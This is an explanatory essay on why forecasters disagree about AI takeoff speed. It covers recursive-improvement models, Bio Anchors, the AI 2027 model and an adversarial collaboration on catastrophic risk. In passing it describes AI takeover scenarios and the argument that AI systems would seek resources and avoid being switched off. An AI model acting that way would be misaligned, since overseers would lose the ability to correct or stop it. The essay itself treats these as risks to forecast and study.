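# Why forecasters keep disagreeing about AI takeoff, and whether ignorance calls for wider intervals

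## What is being forecast, and how far apart the forecasts are

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable than people, and its speed is how long that transition takes. Nobody has observed one, so every estimate of the speed is an extrapolation, usually from measured trends in what AI systems can do or from a model of how research speeds up when machines do more of it. The people who publish these estimates have mostly read the same material, and many have argued with each other for years, but they still disagree on whether the transition will take months or decades and on how soon it will start.

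### Takeoff and timelines

"Timelines" are forecasts of the date when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff speed concerns a duration, and a person can have a firm view of one and hardly any view of the other.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts timelines and takeoff separately. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and his timeline gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His takeoff forecast is for the gap between AGI and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under one year, 50% that it is under four and 75% that it is under ten. Two people who both expect AGI in 2034 could therefore still disagree about takeoff. If one expects a gap of one year and the other a gap of ten, the first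 should prepare for superhuman AI in 2035 and the second in 2044.

The length of a takeoff also depends on where it ends. Alexander has a second, higher endpoint, an AI that could make a century of technological progress in a year if given its own laboratories and factories. His median estimate for the time from AGI to that point is ten years, compared with four for the lower endpoint. He forecasts adoption separately, giving a 50% chance that at least ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. So in most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses human geniuses while offices are still adopting human-level AI.

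### The fast view and the gradual view

"Fast" and "slow" have no settled meaning in this debate. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require dating the start and finish. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the world economy's current rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's "slow" therefore describes an economy growing about six times as fast as today's, and a good part of what he calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom.

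*A slow takeoff might still look fast* applies the test to an economy in which AI substitutes perfectly for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, raising the total from 2 to 4. Four years before AI output reached 1, it was 1/81, a little over 1% of human output. Over those four years the total went from 1.01 to 2, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a doubling. The takeoff therefore barely counts as slow, even though AI output went from about 1% of human output to matching it in four years. In this simplified economy, the test comes down to whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three a year.

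Christiano expects the gradual path because he thinks incredibly powerful AI should have a predecessor that is merely very powerful. Developers are trying to make useful systems, and a slightly worse system ought to be nearly as useful, so people will already have put it to work and changed the world a great deal by the time the better system exists. He thought the gap between AI that allows 50% annual growth and AI that allows 100% would probably last years, rather than months or decades.

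Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, debated the point with Christiano on a Discord server in September 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano's position as a continuous ramp, with the world already looking "pretty crazy" when AGI arrives, and Yudkowsky's as a phase change. Yudkowsky grants that every system has some precursor, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. His main example is chimpanzees, which by his reckoning have nearly all of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas engineers are, so the jump from chimpanzee to human is a poor guide to how a product changes when people are deliberately improving it. Yudkowsky replies that the jump still proves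 that a small addition to a design can open up many abilities at once.

He also doubts that weaker AI would show up in economic statistics, because regulators and institutions move so slowly. He thinks the most likely outcome is that growth stays at around 5% a year and then everyone dies. That takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test, but there would have been no warning in the economic data. Much of the disagreement is about whether slightly weaker AI has only slightly smaller effects, an empirical question on which the two men read the same history differently.

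Forecasters can expect AI takeoff to be gradual and still expect it soon. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover (AI systems in charge, with people unable to stop them) within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

### Reading a forecast

A forecaster who is unsure of a date can spread probability over all the possible dates, and the result is a probability distribution. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, takes one of Kokotajlo's distributions as an example. It concerns AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but the older version is a good one to learn on:

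- 28% for arrival during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029
- 35% for the term after that
- 13% for the next one
- 24% for everything later

The median is the date with half the probability on each side. The first two terms together hold 63%, so the median has to fall in the second of them, and it was 2030. The single likeliest year was 2028, though Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 80% credible interval, the range that he believed had an 80% chance of containing the answer, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. That leaves a tenth of the probability off each end. Ord's worry is that a listener who hears only "four years" will take it to mean three to five. (His own distribution is broader than Kokotajlo's.)

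Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for a hundred quantities, about eighty should contain the answer. A single outcome is weak evidence of calibration. If such an AI arrives in 2031, the date will fall inside Kokotajlo's old interval, but careful and careless forecasters would both quite often get one interval right.

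Forecasters tend to call these ranges "confidence intervals", or CIs, but statisticians use that term for something else. In statistics, a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture a fixed true value in 95% of repeated samples. This does not by itself mean there is a 95% probability that the truth lies in the particular range reported. A range that expresses that kind of belief is called a credible interval. The two are easily confused. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range around that estimate as a "CI" of 1.3 to 3. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the same range as values that would not surprise METR, which makes it a statement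 of belief.

### The spread late in 2026

That estimate changed several forecasters' views, the AI Futures Project's most of all. On 10 November its forecasting team, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, updated their forecasts for two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the milestone in Kokotajlo's distribution above. All of the team now think SAR is likely in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. The team gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

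In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). It published their answers in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, runs separate questions on a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI. Among the sceptics, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has published a median that Ord cites. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus commits only to a decade in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*.

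| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Conditions and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown; November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project (quoted by Mowshowitz) | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
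| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | If it arrives before 2100; April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | As above | Median 2050 | As above |
| Erdil (cited by Forethought) | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Cited in 2026 |
| Marcus | AGI | Probably not this decade | November 2025 |

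Only the AI Futures rows take METR's November estimate into account, so part of the gap between them and the other rows may come from when the forecasts were made. Other forecasters won't necessarily follow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looks at how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google and argues that benchmark-based forecasts badly overstate what it can do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear an AI takeover, the consensus puts extreme risks a few years away, and that the prediction of an overthrown government by next May is an outlier.

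### What definitions explain

Some of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, though both questions are about "general AI". Alexander's answers differ by about a decade depending on whether the question is what AI could do or what employers are using it to do.

Forecasts also depend on different conditions, which forecasters have not always stated clearly. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that its documentation had implied an allowance for political slowdowns, while some of its authors were assuming none. All its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expected governments to intervene could accept those dates and still forecast later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which also makes the dates earlier. The median expert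 gave that an 80% chance. Someone who agreed with both median answers would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their unconditional median would be later than the one in the table.

Forecasts still differ when they concern similar milestones and were made at about the same time. TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI are roughly equally demanding milestones. Before the November update, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was 2030, while the experts' median for the Institute's AGI was 2050. Differences in definition and forecast date explain little of this 20-year gap. The assumption of no slowdown could explain some of it, but explaining all of it would require a political delay of two decades.

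A cleaner comparison comes from 2023, when Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, all answered the same question: in what year could AI replace 99% of current fully remote jobs? Their medians differed widely. Erdil has since moved his forecast earlier, but his median for full automation of remote work is still 2045.

The remaining disagreement is smaller among people who work together, but it doesn't disappear. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030, though the two share a model and a definition and talk regularly at work. They define an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Mowshowitz, who also shortened his timelines in November, puts the chance of SAR in 2027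 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures team calls it likely.

A gap between medians can make a disagreement look larger than it is. Kokotajlo's old interval extended beyond 2050, so it included the experts' median, and Ord points out that the three distributions from 2023 overlap a good deal. The forecasters mostly regard each other's dates as possible but disagree about how probable those dates are, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do before 2030.

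### Who counts as informed

An informed forecaster here means someone who knows the measured trends and the main arguments about takeoff, and who has given a probability or a range for a milestone that others can recognise. The term covers modellers, people who test AI systems, company researchers, and superforecasters who have studied the question, as well as sceptics who meet the same criteria. Being informed does not imply being accurate, which has to be judged from track records.

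It also doesn't mean having all the evidence. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on the November estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Everyone outside the two organisations who changed a forecast because of the estimate was relying largely on METR's judgement.

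So informed people can disagree by two decades about nearly the same milestone. Which assumptions inside a forecast produce its date, and would a reader notice them? Why have years of argument and plenty of new data not brought the forecasters together? How far should one person move on learning that others disagree? People who feel ignorant are usually advised to give a wider interval, but when does that improve a forecast, and when does it only look humble? And how confident should someone with no expertise be, given how well experts and non-experts have predicted AI so far?

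## How hidden assumptions decide what a takeoff forecast says

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff mostly expect it because better AI will do more AI research, which will improve AI further. But discoveries get harder to find as a field uses up its easy ones. A short equation combines the two effects, and one ratio in it determines whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI has taken over the research. Nobody has measured that ratio well, so much of the disagreement over takeoff comes from the values forecasters choose for it and from the simplifications that make the equation possible.

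### The feedback equation

Let A stand for the level of AI software, meaning roughly how much work AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows a law from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. With λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 62% faster rather than twice as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises.

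Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E, and merging the constants into a single k, gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, the exponent is zero, and software keeps growing at the constant rate k. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r, so the growth rate rises when r is above 1 and falls when it is below 1.

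r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1.2, one doubling of research yields 1.2 doublings of software. Those software doublings then supply 1.2 doublings of research, so each round is bigger than the last, whereas if r is 0.8, each round is smaller.

Modest differences in r have large effects on timing. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold, and the table shows how long they take in total, as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes.

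| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 | 20 |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software progress now takes to double the efficiency of training. Ten doublings would then take a little over two years at r = 1.2, just under four years at r = 1, and about seven and a half years at r = 0.8. Forecasters who agree on the equation and on today's rate of progress could therefore still differ by more than five years because they assume different values of r.

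At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 7.7 times the length of the first one. Software can't become infinitely good, so r must eventually drop below 1, and the forecaster has to decide when. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude short of its limits when AI first automates AI research. They admit that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

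### Published estimates of r

An earlier study that Epoch AI cites put r at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, far below 1. For software, r seems to be higher. Epoch AI's best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each update improves its play and record how many tests they run. Those records gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be a little above 1. In four other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the median estimates were above 1. But for each of those fields Epoch AI had only one average growth rate to compare with the number of people publishing papers, and it gave the chess result more weight.

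Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found higher values, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their 90% credible intervals are wide (the widest is 0.38 to 2.7), and only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.2, lies wholly above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that paper counts miss ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, which makes measured effort a poor guide to real effort. They also had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate, and they call the evidence for this quite weak.

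Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes more confidently from the same kind of data that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so r is probably above 1. Davidson and Houlden then tried to adjust r for how a world of automated research would differ from the past.

| Consideration | Median r after including it |
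|---|---|
| Measured progress in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable, as well as cheaper to run | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The starting value is measured, but most of the adjustments are judgements, and the median moves between 1.2 and 4 as the adjustments are applied. Davidson and Houlden's final range is 0.4 to 3.6. They think there is about a 60% chance that automated research compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten.

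A forecast can also depend heavily on λ and β separately, even when r stays the same. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress. Most economists assume that it less than doubles the rate, and Davidson and Houlden's median for λ is 0.6. If λ is 0.6 and r is still 1.4, the 17 months become about three years, and software has to improve roughly a millionfold, instead of a few hundredfold, before progress is ten times faster.

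Another problem with A is that the feedback argument requires it to measure how many AI researchers the chips can run, whereas existing estimates of r for AI are mostly based on how much compute developers need to train a model to a given level. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar r is under the two measures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency gains, which get more AI research out of each chip, separately from capability gains, which shrink the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The model treats research tasks as complements, so extra AI labour on some of them is a poor replacement for human work on the rest.

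### Whether computing power limits the loop

The feedback equation leaves out experiments. Researchers need chips to run them, and the supply of chips stays fixed in a feedback loop driven by software alone. Adding AI researchers still helps if careful thought can replace some experiments, but if every good idea needs a large test run, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same chips.

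Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, thinking can replace computing power well enough that the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are, so an explosion would require discoveries to get easier as software improves, which few people expect.

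Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. As chips got cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought far more computing power per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the scale of the newest models instead of raw computing power. These experiments get more expensive as the models grow, so cheaper chips don't necessarily buy more of them. This lowered the estimate to −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support an explosion or rule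 one out, depending on whether the economist assumes that researchers need raw computing power or experiments near the scale of the newest models.

The data can't settle the choice. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI's split between research and training was one to three in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently, but their figures are far apart.

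Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, an elasticity of exactly 1. They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power, which leaves labour with one-third of the weight. This divides all their estimates of r by three, so the highest falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden also assume an elasticity of 1, but they reduce r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. They argue that growth in computing power never allowed more tests at the scale of the newest models, so losing that growth should matter less than it first appears.

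Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by estimating how strong the whole loop is now. They measure AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark results. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents arrived, about 60% of the gain needed, but they see evidence that this figure is growing. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

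An explosion is still possible if r for software is below 1, because extra output can pay for more chips and AI can help design them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that automates all software research and only 5% of work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. A forecast can therefore depend as much on whether the forecaster counts only software or the wider economy as on the value of r.

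### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, *Bio Anchors*, was the most influential AI timelines forecast of its period. Its model had no feedback loop. Cotra estimated how much computation training transformative AI would take and how fast the supply of computation was growing, then calculated when there would be enough. She measured supply as "effective compute", which is raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

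Nobody knew the requirement, so she took several guesses from biology and weighted them. One was based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and another on the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. These anchors attracted most of the criticism, including Yudkowsky's complaint that AI would arrive by a route they didn't apply to. But according to Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the model's dates.

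The growth rate mattered much more. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in his 2023 update of her model, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. In 2025 John Crox compared their assumptions with data that Epoch AI had since collected, and found that it had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year. This was because the computation developers had grew by a factor of 3.6 each year (the match with the forecast is a coincidence), and the efficiency with which they used it grew by a factor of 3.0.

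Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and the requirement as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The number of years needed to cross it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of annual growth:

- at 3.6 times a year, 12 ÷ 0.556 = about 22 years
- at 10.7 times a year, 12 ÷ 1.029 = about 12 years

By comparison, a tenfold error in the requirement would have moved the date by less than two years at the slower rate. This arithmetic leaves out much of the model, but the full model behaves similarly. Its median moved from 2053 to 2043 when Davidson added AI's contribution to its own improvement, and to 2030 when Crox reran Davidson's version with Epoch AI's growth figures.

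Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year when it turned out to be about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She reduced that figure because she expected researchers to make slower progress on something as broad as transformative AI than on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching the 2012 system was an easy task with few gains left to find, while the newest models still had plenty of room for improvement.

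Cotra acknowledged in her report, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," and added that she had thought about this component the least of the model's four main ones. The assumption was hidden only in the sense that readers had no reason to give that passage more weight than the many pages on brains and evolution.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist did notice it. He argued that the elaborate model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computation, would continue. He also briefly pointed to Cotra's caveat about algorithms, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander, who went on to co-write *AI 2027*, thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. He thinks most of Cotra's framework held up, but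 that one badly estimated input was enough to spoil the forecast.

That verdict is provisional. The measured growth rates were higher than Cotra's estimates, but the corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast, and Alexander's evidence for it is that it matches what informed people now expect. If AGI arrives in 2045, another mistake in the model will have mattered more.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

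The decisive assumption in the model behind *AI 2027* was the shape of a curve, rather than a number as in *Bio Anchors*. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025 alongside a model of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches their best engineers at coding while running faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. The modellers estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need and how long each doubling would take.

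In most simulations the doubling time stayed constant or lengthened, but in about 45% of simulations growth was super-exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24. These times add up to ten times the first, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length.

| Increase needed in the time horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
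|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| A millionfold | 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| A billionfold | 30 | 120 months | 38 months |

AI that starts a thousand times further from the goal takes 40 months longer to reach it if growth is steady, but at most nine months longer if growth is super-exponential.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. Its main objection was that the super-exponential term drove the result, although the authors had offered little evidence for that term. Critics who reran the model with a wide range of starting horizons, some of them absurd, got medians that only ranged from 2027 to 2035. A term that operates in fewer than half the simulations can influence the median this much because if 45% of simulations finish early whatever their other inputs, only another 5% need to finish early for the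 median to be early too.

The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research on the way to a superhuman coder, which shortened the forecast again. Critics thought this counted some evidence twice, because the recent quickening of the METR trend could be a sign of either faster research or super-exponential growth, but hardly full evidence for both. Eli Lifland, the model's main author, replied that the effects are distinct. AI can make researchers faster, and longer tasks may also become easier to master, since someone who can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one. He agreed that the super-exponential term was crude, worked badly when the starting horizon was very low, and should have been more prominent in the write-up. He still thought that super-exponential growth deserved substantial probability.

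The authors have also replied that many of their simulations contain no software explosion. This addresses the objection that the model always assumes one, but it does less to address titotal's complaint, which was about the shape of the trend before AI automates research. A modeller could set r well below 1 and still get an early superhuman coder from the super-exponential term alone.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that links the time horizon to the computing power and research labour behind it. The new version put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because the project assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Users still have to make judgements that no dataset settles, which helps explain why Kokotajlo and Lifland got medians two years apart from the same model early in 2026.

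### Tests that expose a hidden premise

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how far the result moves. In *Bio Anchors*, correcting only the growth in raw computation cuts the wait for the twelve orders of magnitude from 22 years to about 18, while correcting only algorithmic progress cuts it to about 13. A reader with those two numbers would have known to question algorithmic progress first. As Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, Cotra discussed which inputs mattered and gave readers a tool for changing them, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Varying an input helps only if the forecaster tries values far enough from the best guess.

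We can run the same test on Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r. If they had used Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds cut for limited computing power instead of their own cut of a quarter, and changed nothing else, their median r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.5. If the range around the median kept the same proportions, the chance that r is above 1 would drop from nearly 60% to about 20%. Both cuts come from economists who know the field well, so most readers would have trouble choosing between them.

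Running a model on past data is a stronger check, because the answer is already known. Crox's comparison did this, and a few years of data were enough to expose the growth assumption. The check works less well on the shape of a curve. According to Chan and colleagues, METR's time horizon at first doubled roughly every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The doubling time could be shortening steadily, as the super-exponential term assumes. Alexander instead treats the change as a one-time drop, caused by new methods that let a model spend more computation on each question. If so, the doubling time may now hold steady. Both readings fit the data so far reasonably well, but they lead to very different forecasts.

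No past data can test the feedback equation in the conditions where it matters most. Economists have checked it against research workforces that grew by a few percent a year, but an automated workforce might grow a hundredfold in months.

Forecasters can also replace a fixed input with a distribution. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised *Bio Anchors* for using single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation, which made its forecast overconfident. If Cotra had given algorithmic progress a range from 30% to 200% a year, her forecast would have included much earlier dates, and readers would have seen how much it depended on the rate of algorithmic progress.

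Davidson and Houlden draw each main input at random from a distribution, run the model, and repeat this many times. The spread of results reflects their uncertainty only about the inputs they chose to vary. Every run assumes that thinking and computing power substitute for each other with an elasticity of exactly 1, although Whitfill and Wu estimated values near 0 and above 2.5 from their data. Every run also assumes that progress follows smooth trends, with no new kind of AI that leaps ahead and no point at which current methods stop working. Davidson and Houlden say that the model therefore underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

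## Why argument and new evidence leave the gap open

Forecasters who disagree about r, or about the shape of a trend, could try to settle the matter by arguing or by waiting for more data. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested argument by paying 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger of AI to spend eight weeks on the question together. Their forecasts hardly changed. New data has not helped much more, partly because rival views of takeoff predict similar things for the next few years.

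### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together under a neutral moderator. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It measured disagreement about this risk, and none of its questions were directly about how fast a takeoff would be, though a few come close.

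The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing for concern and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

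| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Argument accounts for only part of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and they would have seen news of that reaction without the study. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared, one had decided that an AI takeover was more likely to leave survivors, and one gave no reason. So at most three concerned participants changed their forecasts because of something they heard in the study. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

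The choice of participants may also have made movement less likely. The sceptics came from the Institute's 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion there had also failed to move either side much. Anyone easily persuaded by a few months of argument was less likely to be in the sceptical group by 2023.

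People in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Several in that last group said the work had shown when each theory held, which is useful even if neither side changes its mind.

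### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the groups kept disagreeing. The groups might not have engaged with each other's arguments. They might have expected different things to happen by 2030, or agreed about 2030 but disagreed about what would happen later. Or they might have disagreed about how to forecast anything new, not only AI.

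The evidence suggests that the two sides had engaged with each other's arguments. At the end, participants wrote down the three best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. The sceptics argued that many things have to go wrong before everyone dies, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. Concerned participants who tried to state the sceptics' case gave nearly the same list.

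The sceptics could also describe the other side's worries. They mentioned that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend (the alignment problem), and that companies have reasons to hurry. They also knew the argument that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals (instrumental convergence).

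Sceptics often gave precaution, the idea that a small chance of something terrible deserves attention, as one of the best reasons for concern. The concerned participants used that argument much less, probably because they didn't think the chance was small.

Rosenberg and colleagues call all this moderate evidence. Someone can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength, and some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them. But most people in each group said they were satisfied with the other group, and 80 hours is far more than most people will ever spend on an opponent's arguments.

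### How to score a crux

If the two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen by 2030, they should have been able to find events whose outcomes would bring their views closer. Two people might agree about how dangerous it would be for AI to improve itself but disagree about whether it will start doing so soon. Most of their disagreement would disappear once they found out whether it had happened.

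Participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidates for such a crux. They spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of them, and about an hour each on four. For every candidate, participants gave the probability that it would happen by 2030 and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then worked out each person's implied probability of catastrophe if it did not happen.

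Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a participant who puts catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, she will lower her forecast to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The two possible forecasts have to average out to the one she holds now:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Someone who expected new information to raise her forecast on average should have raised it already.

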